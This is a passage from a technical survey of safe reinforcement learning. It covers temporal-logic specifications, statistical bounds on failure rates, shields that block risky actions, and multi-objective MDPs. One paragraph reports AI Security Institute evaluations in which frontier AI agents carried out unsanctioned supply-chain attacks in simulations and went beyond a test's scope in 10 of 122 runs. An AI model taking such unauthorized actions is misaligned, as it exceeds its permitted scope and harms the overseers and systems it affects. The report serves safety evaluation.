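During training, the agent practises many such sequences. When the agent receives a new formula, the program builds a limit-deterministic automaton and searches it for every path that reaches an accepting memory state and then returns to a memory state already on the path. This return forms a cycle, and repeating it corresponds to a never-ending task. Each path gives a sequence of tasks, and the agent follows the one it estimates is most valuable from its current position. It chooses again whenever the memory state changes.

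An agent that considers the whole sequence of subtasks can make better choices than one that handles them one at a time, as many earlier methods do. If it must visit a blue region and then a green one, it can choose a blue region close to a green one, even if another blue region is nearer at the start. If it may go to either green or yellow but must avoid blue, it can choose the destination with the safer route.

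Jackermeier and Abate discount every step rather than only the accepting visits. This gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, but it may then accept a lower probability of success, for example by taking a shorter but less reliable route to a goal. In their experiments on several environments, their method, DeepLTL, satisfied formulas more often and more efficiently than earlier methods.

### Repairing a specification that is hard to learn

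A formula can describe the task correctly and still give an agent too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that revises such specifications. It works with SpectRL, a language for combining reach-avoid tasks in sequence or as alternatives. One can draw a SpectRL specification as a graph in which each edge is a reach-avoid task. AutoSpec looks for edges on which the agent succeeds too rarely and tries four kinds of changes in turn:

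- It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has been able to reach, and removes places where runs have failed from the safe region.
- It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
- It divides the region where the edge starts and keeps the part from which runs succeed.
- It adds a detour through another region in the graph.

Every run that satisfies the revised specification also satisfies the original, so the agent's success rate on the revised task is a lower bound on its success rate on the original task.

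Ambadkar and colleagues tested each kind of change on navigation tasks designed to need it. In one task, the goal region included a room the agent couldn't escape. Removing that room from the region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Avoiding a dangerous narrow passage raised it from 30% to 75%, and adding a waypoint to a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. When some starting positions made the task impossible, excluding them raised the rate from 40% to 80%, though this may be partly because the remaining starting positions were easier.

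The largest test used 100 rooms and a sequence of regions with two choices along the way. AutoSpec raised the estimated success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. When the program placed the walls and regions at random, the rate was about 60% with AutoSpec and 20% without it. The revisions increased the running time from about 240 to 390 seconds.

Ambadkar and colleagues calculated these rates by multiplying the success rates of the edges along the best path. As with chained certificates, the product is accurate only if each edge's success rate holds in the states where the previous edge ends. A direct test would run the whole sequence from the start.

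AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. In the 100-room task, it could not revise the later edges when combined with a learning algorithm that spreads its practice over all edges at once, because the agent never succeeded on those edges.

### Large automata and wrong labels

The automaton for an ordered visit to $n$ places is small, because it only has to record how many the run has visited so far. If the places may come in any order, a deterministic automaton has to record which ones the run has visited, and this takes $2^n$ memory states. The formula

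$$\mathrm{F}\,p_1\wedge\mathrm{F}\,p_2\wedge\dots\wedge\mathrm{F}\,p_n$$

grows by only one term for each place, so the automaton grows exponentially with the formula. On the grid of 25 by 25 cells, three places in order give 625 × 4 = 2,500 product states, and ten places in any order give 640,000. Requiring several formulas together has a similar effect, since the numbers of memory states can multiply. Updating the memory during the run avoids storing the whole product, but the agent still has to learn what to do for each memory state it may encounter.

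The automaton also depends on correct labels. In a grid, the location of A is given in the program, but a real robot may have to recognise A from a camera image. Suppose the detector wrongly reports A in 0.1% of steps. Over 1,000 steps away from A, the probability of at least one false report is about 63%. A false report changes the memory state to "A visited", and the robot heads for B without having been to A. The reward machine uses the same labels, so it gives the full reward for such a run. The measured success rate can therefore be high even if the robot often skips A. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing the labels with an independent record of where the robot went.

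### Requirements that expire

Littman and colleagues (2017) address the lack of sample bounds by changing the logic. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires with a small fixed probability at every step. "Eventually A" then means that the run visits A before the operator expires, and "always safe" means that the run stays safe until the operator expires. Events in the distant future have little effect, so an agent can learn these requirements from limited experience.

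The probabilities now depend on the expiry rate. If an operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, the probability of "eventually at the goal" equals the score for reaching the goal with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore again prefers the shorter of the two routes compared under that factor, which fails three times as often as the longer one.

Expiry also weakens long-term safety requirements. A robot that is certain to fall at step 1,000 satisfies "always upright" with a probability of more than 99.99%, because the requirement has almost certainly expired by then. Lowering the expiry probability to 0.0001 reduces the probability of satisfaction to about 10%, but the requirement then lasts 10,000 steps on average, so the agent needs correspondingly longer runs to learn from.

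## Testing and enforcing a probability threshold

Developers have to check whether a trained agent meets its probability threshold. The most direct way is to run the agent many times and count the failures. If they have a model of the environment, they can instead use a program to calculate a bound on the probability of failure. They can also enforce the threshold while the agent acts by blocking actions that are too risky.

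### Counting failures

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure probability is ε, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After about 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per run. An agent that fails more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all those runs without a failure.

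If $k$ of the runs fail, the upper bound is the ε at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had a probability of only β:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\beta$$

With β = 0.05, one failure raises the number of runs needed for the same limit to about 4,700, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) use this formula with β set to one in ten million. They ran a simulated robot about 10,000 times and obtained an upper bound of 0.9%, which implies roughly 45 failures in those runs. At 95% confidence, the same runs would have given a bound of about 0.6%, so the much higher confidence raised the bound by only about 0.3 percentage points.

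Testers of frontier AI agents also count the runs in which agents do something unauthorized. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a different cyber evaluation, AISI found that agents had gone beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. One of those 10 was among the 35 runs involving GPT-5.6 Sol. If those 35 runs were independent repeats of one test, the observed rate would be about 3%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be about 13%.

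### The threshold and the confidence

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is a requirement on the agent, and further testing doesn't change how often the agent fails. The 95% measures how strong the evidence is, and it can rise with every run. Belzner and Wirsing put both numbers into the specification. Their method, PSyCo, uses requirements such as

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.85}(\Box\phi)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{C}_{\ge 0.98}$$

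where $\Box\phi$ means that the condition φ holds at every step. A run must be safe with probability at least 0.85, and the tester must be at least 98% confident of this.

PSyCo calculates the confidence with Bayesian statistics. Before the first run, it treats every safety probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $s$ safe and $v$ unsafe runs, the safety probability follows a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$, and the confidence is the share of this distribution above 0.85. If every run has been safe, that share is $1-0.85^{s+1}$, so 24 safe runs are enough. If one run has been unsafe, the agent needs 35 safe runs.

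After every run, the program updates the confidence that the agent meets the requirement, and it stops testing once this reaches 98% or falls to 2%. Stopping early saves runs, but it also gives an agent that is slightly too unsafe many chances to pass. An agent that is safe in 84.9% of runs has a 2.0% chance of passing after 24 runs, a further 1.2% chance of passing after 36, and more chances after that. The 98% is correct on average over all the safety probabilities that seemed equally plausible at the start, but the chance of error for a particular agent can exceed 2%. A tester who wants to limit the error for each agent can fix the number of runs in advance.

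PSyCo also uses the confidence $c$ during training, to decide how much the return should count compared with the cost of violations. The weight on the return is

$$\lambda=\frac{\max(0,\ c-0.98)}{0.02}$$

and the weight on the cost is 1 − λ. Below 98% confidence, the agent works only on reducing violations. At 99%, return and cost count equally.

In one experiment, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible without colliding with it more than a set number of times. The share of runs that stayed within this limit settled just above the required 85%. Belzner and Wirsing compared this with a version that used the observed share of safe runs instead of the confidence. That version was safer than required and earned a lower return. One likely reason is that its weight on the return stays low even with plenty of evidence. If 900 of 1,000 runs are safe, its weight is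 one third, but the confidence that the agent meets the 85% requirement is almost 100%, so PSyCo's weight is almost 1.

### When the bound no longer applies

All of these calculations assume independent runs. Suppose a tester runs a robot 100 times in each of 30 buildings, and whether it fails depends entirely on the building. If none of the 3,000 runs fails, they count as only 30 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure probability is about 10% instead of 0.1%. In AISI's evaluation, the 10 runs contained 19 out-of-scope actions, which came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Treating them as 19 separate incidents would overstate the evidence.

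The environment must also be the same in testing and in use. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of runs on wet floors and never on dry ones. If floors are wet in 1% of test runs and 20% of runs in use, its failure probability is 0.05% in testing and 1% in use. More test runs under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 0.05% more precise. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) call it a trivial assumption that sampled training runs represent those in deployment, but they also list differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

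Safety is also harder to estimate while an agent is learning, because every update changes its policy. Belzner and Wirsing's program combines runs from successive policies, and they warn that the resulting estimates need careful interpretation. In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The agent often collided under its early policies, and for a while those failures made it look less safe than it had become.

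Belzner and Wirsing tested the current policy on its own by freezing it after every 1,000 training episodes and running it up to 1,000 more times. In the particle experiment, they did this 60 times during training. If 60 policies all fell just short of the requirement and each had a 2% chance of passing anyway, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one passed. Anyone who selects a policy because it passed such a test should therefore test it again on new runs.

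### Bounding the risk with a model

Test runs measure the failure rate averaged over starting states. A robot that always fails from one starting position in 2,000 can meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it will fail every time for an owner who always starts it there. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a program that bounds a neural-network controller's failure probability from every starting state in a region.

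MOSAIC bounds the probability that a run enters a failure state within a fixed number of steps. It requires the equations of motion, which must be deterministic. Randomness comes from faults in the controller. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice in a row.

Since there are infinitely many starting states, MOSAIC groups them into boxes, in which each variable, such as the angle of a pole, has a range of values. It then works forwards:

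1. It splits a box until it can prove, for each piece, which action the network chooses everywhere in that piece. The proof uses upper and lower bounds on the network's output.
2. For each piece, it computes a box that contains every state to which the action could lead, and another for the case in which the action runs twice.
3. It repeats this for the new boxes until it reaches the last time step. A box that overlaps the failure states counts as a failure.

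These boxes form a finite MDP. The "choice" in each box is which piece contains the true state. The highest failure probability over all choices is an upper bound for every state in the starting box. If this bound is too high, the program can split the starting box and repeat the calculation.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two simulated controllers, one that kept a pendulum upright and one that balanced a pole on a moving cart. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure within 7 steps was 0, and further splitting revealed more such areas. For the cart, the bound was close to 0 over large parts of the starting region. The pendulum's model grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The cart's model had up to 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes.

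Seven steps is very short for controllers that trained in episodes of up to 1,000, and Bacci and Parker leave longer horizons to future work. The bounds tend to loosen with the horizon because each new box also contains states that no run can reach. If every step made a box 20% wider, its width would grow by a factor of 3.6 after 7 steps and about 9,000 after 50. Splitting the boxes counteracts this but makes the model larger. Because a fault can occur at every step, the number of possible sequences of normal and repeated actions also grows, from $2^7=128$ after 7 steps to about $10^{15}$ after 50. MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, so a high upper bound may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the boxes are too coarse.

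Supermartingale certificates for reaching a target also rely on a known model, but they set no limit on the number of steps.

### Carrying a bound over to a new policy

Cloete and colleagues deal with changing policies by testing one policy thoroughly and limiting how far a new one may differ from it. If the environment stays the same, it contributes the same factors to a trajectory's probability under both policies. Suppose that, in every state, the new policy takes each action with at most α times the probability that the tested base policy does. (For continuous actions, probability densities take the place of probabilities.) A trajectory with $T$ decisions is then at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely under the new policy. Adding up all the trajectories that fail gives

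$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(\text{failure})\ \le\ \alpha^T\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{base}}(\text{failure})$$

The training algorithm for the humanoid had to estimate how each update would affect safety. With SPoRt, one batch of test runs on the base policy covers every later policy that respects the limit α, and the tester doesn't need to know how the environment works. The inequality also extends to a changed environment if there is a known bound on how much more likely each transition has become.

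A program enforces the limit by replacing the agent's proposed policy with the closest permitted one at every step. This leaves the agent some freedom only if the base policy is fairly random. The new policy can't take any action that the base policy never takes, so if the base policy always takes the same action in a state, the new policy must too.

The test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. The base policy's failure bound of 0.9% applied to runs of at most 21 decisions. The bound for a new policy is 2.5% with α = 1.05 and about 10% with α = 1.12. Near α = 1.25 it reaches 100% and becomes useless.

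Cloete and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes at each of several values of α. The upper bounds from these episodes stayed at about 2.5% up to α = 1.25. If they used the same confidence as for the base policy, this means only about three failures in 1,000 episodes. The bound calculated in advance was therefore far too pessimistic for this robot.

The new policy's objective was to reach the goal faster:

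| Policy | Average steps to goal | Bound before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 14.0 | 0.9% |
| New policy, α = 1.12 | 13.7 | about 10% |
| New policy trained under the limit, α = 100 | 12.0 | none |
| New policy trained without regard to the hazard, α = 100 | 11.3 | none |

With an advance guarantee of 10%, the robot thus became about 2% faster. With α = 100, the policy trained under the limit was 14% faster and its bound from test episodes was still about 2.5%, but that bound was available only after the robot had run. At the same setting, the policy trained without regard to the hazard failed much more often.

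The exponent $T$ makes SPoRt unsuitable for long runs. To keep $T$ small, Cloete and colleagues let the robot decide only a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum length of a run from 100 decisions to 21. With 100 decisions and the same starting bound, a guarantee of 10% would allow the new policy to raise the probability of any action by only about 2.4%.

### Blocking risky actions

A shield is a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A probabilistic shield calculates the highest probability of staying safe that remains attainable after action $a$ in state $s$:

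$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the highest attainable safety probability from the next state. If $Q(s,a)$ is below the threshold, the shield blocks the action.

When the robot wobbles with three decisions left, it can stay safe with probability 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 if it takes a recovery step and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 if it crouches. A shield with a threshold of 0.75 therefore allows the recovery step and blocks the crouch.

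When nothing is random, a single simulation can replace the calculation. The reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues provides such a shield. It simulates the proposed action followed by the learned reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run reaches the target safely, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the reach-avoid policy takes over.

#### Measuring from the present or from the start

The value $Q(s,a)$ assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the present action. Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions and can choose each time between a completely safe route and a shortcut with a 1% risk of an accident. A shield with a threshold of 99% allows the shortcut, because the robot could take the safe route from then on. At the next decision, the shield repeats the calculation from the new state and again allows a risk of 1%. A robot that takes every shortcut has an accident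 with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

A shield that measures risk from the start of the run allows only one shortcut. The shortcut uses up the whole allowance even when nothing goes wrong, because an accident has already happened in the other 1% of runs. The shield therefore has to track how much risk the agent has taken so far.

Where to start measuring the probability depends on the purpose of the limit. A warehouse that wants at most 1% of shifts to include an accident has to measure from the start of the shift. A hospital where each decision affects a different patient may well want a limit of 1% per decision. A 5% limit measured only from the start can allow an agent to crash deliberately in a state that only 1% of its runs reach, even if a safe action is available there. A shield that measures from the present state would block the crash.

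### A shield from a fixed set of data

Most shields require the transition probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, May 2026) shows how to calculate a shield from a fixed dataset of past runs instead. This suits offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from existing data and can't experiment. The method still requires knowing which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe or count as the target.

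Their program gives each transition probability an interval around its estimate. For an action that appears $N$ times in the data, the interval extends on each side by

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the allowed chance that this particular interval misses the true value. The program then calculates each action's best reach-avoid probability under the worst transition probabilities in the intervals.

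Suppose an action leads to the target in 95% of 1,000 observations and into a hole in the other 5%. If the model has 200 transitions and a total error allowance of 10%, $\delta_T$ is 0.0005 and η is about 0.064. The action's worst-case probability of success is therefore about 0.886. A shield with a 10% limit on failure probability blocks the action, even though its estimated failure probability is 5%. With 10,000 observations and the same percentages, η falls to about 0.02 and the shield allows the action.

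Galesloot and colleagues measure risk from the present state and say that they ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable. They used a tolerance of 20% per action in three of their four benchmarks. If ten decisions each used the full tolerance, the probability of failure would be 89%. They guarantee that, with high probability, every allowed action can be followed by some policy that succeeds with probability at least 80%, but they don't guarantee that the agent will follow such a policy.

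This difference appeared in the Frozen Lake experiments, where an agent crosses slippery ice and has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. With small datasets, the shielded methods learned policies that avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The shield kept the goal reachable, but nothing forced the agent to go there.

Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two methods for improving on the policy that produced the data. One of these methods keeps that policy's behaviour wherever the dataset has too few examples. Over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the shielded versions trained on small datasets earned more reward, both on average and in the worst 1% of repetitions. In a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% with the shield was higher than the overall average without it. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions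 performed about equally well.

These results are returns, not failure probabilities. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in these benchmarks, so a negative average return shows that the agent sometimes enters them. An agent could exceed the tolerance and still have a positive average. With more observations, the intervals narrow and the shield allows more actions at the same tolerance, which lowered the return of the shielded original policy in some benchmarks.

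### A budget for the whole run

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the risk from the start of the run. It handles regular safety properties, which are rules whose violations a finite automaton can recognise after finitely many steps. In the video game Seaquest, for example, one rule requires a submarine that has picked up a diver to surface within 30 steps. The automaton for this rule needs 31 memory states. In environments small enough to store a value for every state, RECREG adds the automaton's current memory state to the state of the environment.

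RECREG trains a task policy to collect reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below the budget $\varepsilon_t$ for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The budgets for all steps must add up to at most ε, the limit for the run.

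Goodall and Belardinelli state that this keeps the total risk at or below ε, provided that the backup policy's risk from the starting state is also below ε. This condition appears to be slightly too weak. Suppose that ε is 1%, that the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.9%, and that the robot can avoid all risk afterwards. In the runs that survive the first step, the task policy can still use up the budgets of all later steps, which add up to almost 1%, bringing the total risk to nearly 1.9%. In general, the total risk is at most the backup policy's risk from the start plus the sum of the budgets, so the budgets should add up to no more than ε minus that risk.

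The simplest choice is to allow the same risk at every step. A limit of 1% over 100 decisions then allows 0.01% per decision, so the robot could never take a shortcut with a 1% risk, even though taking one once would stay within the overall limit. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running balance of the remaining allowed risk, from which the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of each action. Subtracting the future risk as well would count the same danger again at every step.

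How strong the guarantee is depends on what one knows about the environment:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the shield can calculate the risks exactly and protects the agent from the first training episode.
- If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee holds with high probability once it has tried every action in every state often enough. For 50 states, a look-ahead of 10 steps and a budget of 0.01% per step, the formula gives about $5\times10^{11}$ tries of each, before constants and logarithms.
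- If the agent learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

The last two versions also assume that a dangerous action shows its danger within a fixed number of steps.

With known transition probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier shield that also limits the risk from the start. ProbShield lets the agent divide its remaining allowance among the possible next states, so a state with a high risk can receive a larger share. This preserves the best policy but gives the agent many more options to learn about. The table shows the return and then the share of safe runs:

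| Task | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
| Mini Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

RECREG earned a higher return on all four tasks. It fell just short of the required safety in media streaming, as ProbShield did in colour bomb. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls to measurement error, and these two are about as large as the reported uncertainty.

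For Seaquest, the agent had to learn a neural-network model of the game and use it to simulate the consequences of its actions. Because this model summarises the run so far, RECREG does not need to add the automaton's memory state. RECREG earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and kept the violation rate low. Its guarantee in such games depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

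## Requiring several event probabilities at once

A warehouse might require its robot to deliver its parcel with a probability of at least 95%, to hit nobody with a probability of at least 99.9%, and to get back to its charger with a probability of at least 90%. There may be a policy for each requirement but no single policy that meets all three. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how a program can find out. Given an MDP, events $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_k$ and a minimum probability $r_i$ for each event, they ask whether some policy π satisfies

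$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi_i)\ \ge\ r_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

Suppose a robot must choose once between two actions. Action a takes it to target 1 with probability 0.9 and to target 2 with probability 0.1. Action b takes it to target 1 with probability 0.2 and to target 2 with probability 0.8. The robot must reach target 1 with probability at least 0.5 and target 2 with probability at least 0.4. Action a fails the requirement for target 2, and action b fails the one for target 1. But if the robot tosses a fair coin to choose the action, it reaches target 1 with probability 0.55 and target 2 with probability 0.45, which meets both requirements.

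If the robot chooses a with probability λ, it reaches the first target with probability $0.2+0.7\lambda$ and the second with probability $0.8-0.7\lambda$. Any λ between 3/7 and 4/7 makes these probabilities at least 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. The two probabilities always sum to 1, so no policy can raise them to 0.6 and 0.5.

### A linear program over expected visits

In an MDP with many states, the event probabilities depend on the policy's choices in a complicated way. Etessami and colleagues avoid this by using a variable $y(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, equal to the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$ during a run. They first assume that every event consists of reaching a set of target states and that a run never leaves a target.

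To see how this works, suppose that action b becomes less reliable. It now leads to target 1 with probability 0.1 and to target 2 with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves the robot at the start. (A robot that keeps choosing b still ends up at the targets with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.) The requirement becomes

$$\begin{aligned}y_a+y_b&=1+0.5\,y_b\\ 0.9\,y_a+0.1\,y_b&\ge 0.5\\ 0.1\,y_a+0.4\,y_b&\ge 0.4\end{aligned}$$

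with $y_a$ and $y_b$ at least 0. The first line is a flow constraint. The robot leaves the starting state as often as it arrives there, if the start of the run counts as one arrival and a failed attempt as another. In general, there is one such equation for each state that is not a target:

$$\sum_a y(s,a)=\alpha(s)+\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,y(s',a')$$

where $\alpha(s)$ is the probability that the run starts in $s$. The other two lines are the thresholds. A run enters a target at most once, so the expected number of entries is the probability of reaching it, and this is a linear function of the variables.

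Problems of this kind are linear programs, which standard software solves in polynomial time. One solution here is $y_a=0.5$ and $y_b=1$, which again gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The corresponding policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its variable, so the robot chooses a with probability 0.5/1.5, or one third, each time it is at the start. Choosing by a fair coin toss each time would give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which violates the requirement for target 2. Action b often returns the robot to the start, so the robot has to choose b more often than a.

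The expected number of visits can be infinite if the agent might stay somewhere forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore remove states from which no target is reachable. They also show that it is enough to search policies that always keep some chance of reaching a target, and under these policies every expected number of visits is finite. For the waiting robot, the variable for waiting appears on both sides of the flow constraint and cancels. This leaves exactly one attempt to finish and the correct probability of 0.9, whereas the recursive equation also allowed larger values.

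### Why the attainable probabilities form a convex set

If two policies attain two lists of probabilities, the agent can toss a coin before the run and follow one policy or the other throughout. Varying the coin's bias lets the agent attain every point on the line segment between the two lists, so the set of attainable lists is convex.

Such an agent has to remember the result of its toss. Etessami and colleagues prove that when the events consist of reaching targets that a run never leaves, some memoryless policy, which chooses actions based on the current state alone, does at least as well. The lists that memoryless policies attain form a convex set too, since they come from a linear program. Suppose a policy with memory attained a list $r$ outside this set. Then there would be non-negative weights $w_i$ for which $\sum_i w_i r_i$ is higher than the weighted sum for any memoryless policy.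 But the weighted sum is an ordinary expected reward, received on entering a target, and some memoryless policy always maximises such a reward, so no such list $r$ exists.

The linear program also limits the number of states in which the agent needs to randomise. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the constraints that the variables be at least 0. Here there is one constraint for each state and one for each threshold, and every state the agent visits has at least one non-zero variable. The agent therefore needs to randomise in at most as many states as there are thresholds. With three thresholds and 10,000 states, it needs to randomise in at most three states.

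### From temporal logic to targets

When the events concern endless runs, a policy may need both randomness and memory. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, a robot guards place A and can leave at any time for place B, from which it can't return. The robot should have a positive probability of guarding A forever and a positive probability of guarding B forever.

A robot that never chooses at random either stays or leaves, so one of the two events has probability 0. The same is true of a robot that chooses at random but has no memory, because even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step means that it eventually leaves with probability 1. To give each event a probability of one half, the robot has to toss a coin once and remember that it has done so.

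Etessami and colleagues reduce such requirements to reaching targets, using the product MDP:

1. They combine the MDP with an automaton for each event.
2. For each group of events, they find the product states from which some policy satisfies the whole group with probability 1.
3. In each of these states, they add an action that commits the agent to the group and leads to a new target for that group.
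4. They solve the linear program, counting an event as satisfied if the run ends in the target of a group that contains it.

The agent follows the resulting policy until it commits to a group of events, then switches to the policy that satisfies that group. For the guard, the linear program would assign probability one half to each of "commit to A" and "commit to B". The program needs a target for each group because one run can satisfy several events, and five events can form 31 groups.

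The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas, even for a single formula. If every threshold only requires a probability to be 1 or above 0, a search through the graph of possible transitions is enough, and the exact transition probabilities don't matter.

The same method can check a system one component at a time. Suppose a camera module passes labels to a planner, and engineers want to verify that whenever the labels meet condition 1 with probability at least 0.99, the planner's output meets condition 2 with probability at least 0.95. They can treat the labels as the choices of a policy and search for a policy that gives condition 1 a probability of at least 0.99 and condition 2 a probability below 0.95. If no such policy exists, the planner passes, and the engineers can check the camera module separately.

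### The Pareto front

Often nobody knows in advance which thresholds are realistic. It then helps to see the whole Pareto front, which contains every attainable list of probabilities where raising any probability requires lowering another.

In an example from Etessami and colleagues, three actions reach two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). A program can find the front by maximising weighted sums of the two probabilities. Putting all the weight on one target gives (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.8). These two points have equal sums under weights of 4 and 3, so the program tries those weights next and finds (0.5, 0.5), which has a higher sum. It repeats this for each pair of neighbouring points and finds nothing better. The front is the two line segments joining the three points. Deterministic policies attain the corners, and mixing the policies for neighbouring corners attains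 the points in between.

Larger models can have too many corners to list. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with $n$ states and two targets whose fronts have at least $n^{c\log n}$ corners for some constant $c$, which grows faster than any polynomial. They therefore compute an approximate front. This is a set of attainable lists such that, for every attainable list $r$, the set contains a list $t$ with

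$$r_i\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon)\,t_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

For a fixed number of events, the time this takes is polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε.

The error is relative, so even a small ε can allow a large increase in risk. With ε = 0.1, a list with a safety probability of 0.90 can replace one with 0.99, although the risk is ten times as high. To keep a 1% risk from rising above about 1.1%, ε has to be about 0.001.

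The amount of computation also grows with the number of events. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's approximation method divides the range of each probability into steps of a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, there are 49 steps between 0.01 and 1. The front then needs at most about 49 points for two events, but could need $49^4$, or almost 6 million, for five. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives a similar bound for long-run average rewards, exponential in the number of objectives.

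In finite models, each point on the front has a policy that attains it exactly. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) points out that in general programs, policies may only come arbitrarily close to some points. For example, if a program picks a whole number $n$ and then succeeds with probability $1-1/n$, its success probability can approach 1 but never reach it.

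### One requirement for every run

Some requirements should hold without exception. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) combines one sure requirement with several probability thresholds. A sure requirement must hold in every possible run, including runs with probability 0. Whether it can be met doesn't depend on the exact transition probabilities, so one can analyse it by treating chance as an opponent.

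Their example is a game show with two prizes, a bike and a surfboard. The contestant chooses one of two pairs of dice and then rolls either die of that pair:

| | Red die | Green die |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3 faces "repeat", 1 both prizes, 2 bike | 6 faces surfboard |
| Pair 2 | 3 faces "repeat", 1 both prizes, 2 surfboard | 2 faces both prizes, 2 bike, 2 surfboard |

After "repeat", the contestant rolls again and may switch dice. The show is live, so the contestant has to fix a maximum number of red rolls in advance. Rolling the red die until it shows a prize would end the game with probability 1, but it would break this rule, because an endless series of repeats is possible.

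Without the rule, a contestant who keeps rolling the red die of pair 1 wins the bike with probability 1 and the surfboard with probability 1/3. With the rule, the contestant has to switch to the green die after $n$ red rolls and wins the bike with probability $1-2^{-n}$. This probability is above 0.99 after seven red rolls, but it stays below 1 for every $n$.

Berthon and colleagues show more generally that if some policy meets all the thresholds with some margin, one can add any sure requirement that can be satisfied from every state. The agent follows the policy for a large fixed number of steps, then switches to one that guarantees the sure requirement. This works because the sure requirements they consider depend only on what happens in the long run.

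Thresholds exactly on the Pareto front are harder to decide, because only some remain attainable. A contestant can pick pair 2, roll the red die once and then, if necessary, roll the green die. This strategy wins the bike with probability 1/2 and the surfboard with probability 5/6. It follows the rule and reaches a point on the front. Berthon and colleagues' algorithm has to compute exact fronts to decide such cases.

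One prize can also have strict priority over the other. If the bike has priority, there is no best policy, since one more red roll always helps. If the surfboard has priority, the best policy is to pick pair 1 and roll the green die, which guarantees the surfboard but never wins the bike. With pair 2 and up to ten red rolls, the contestant would win the surfboard with probability 99.97% and the bike with probability 33%. Strict priority rules this policy out because its probability of winning the surfboard is 0.03 percentage points lower.

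Sproston (2026), in *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives*, extends these results to MDPs with clocks, in which the agent also chooses how long to wait before acting. Sproston shows that a policy may have to randomise over waiting times as well as actions. The method groups the clock values into finitely many classes, which gives an ordinary finite MDP, but this MDP can be exponentially larger than the original description. The table shows upper bounds on the running time when each event consists of reaching a target that the run never leaves:

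| Requirements | Running time in the size of the model |
|---|---|
| Several thresholds | polynomial |
| One sure requirement, several thresholds of the form "more than p" | slightly more than polynomial |
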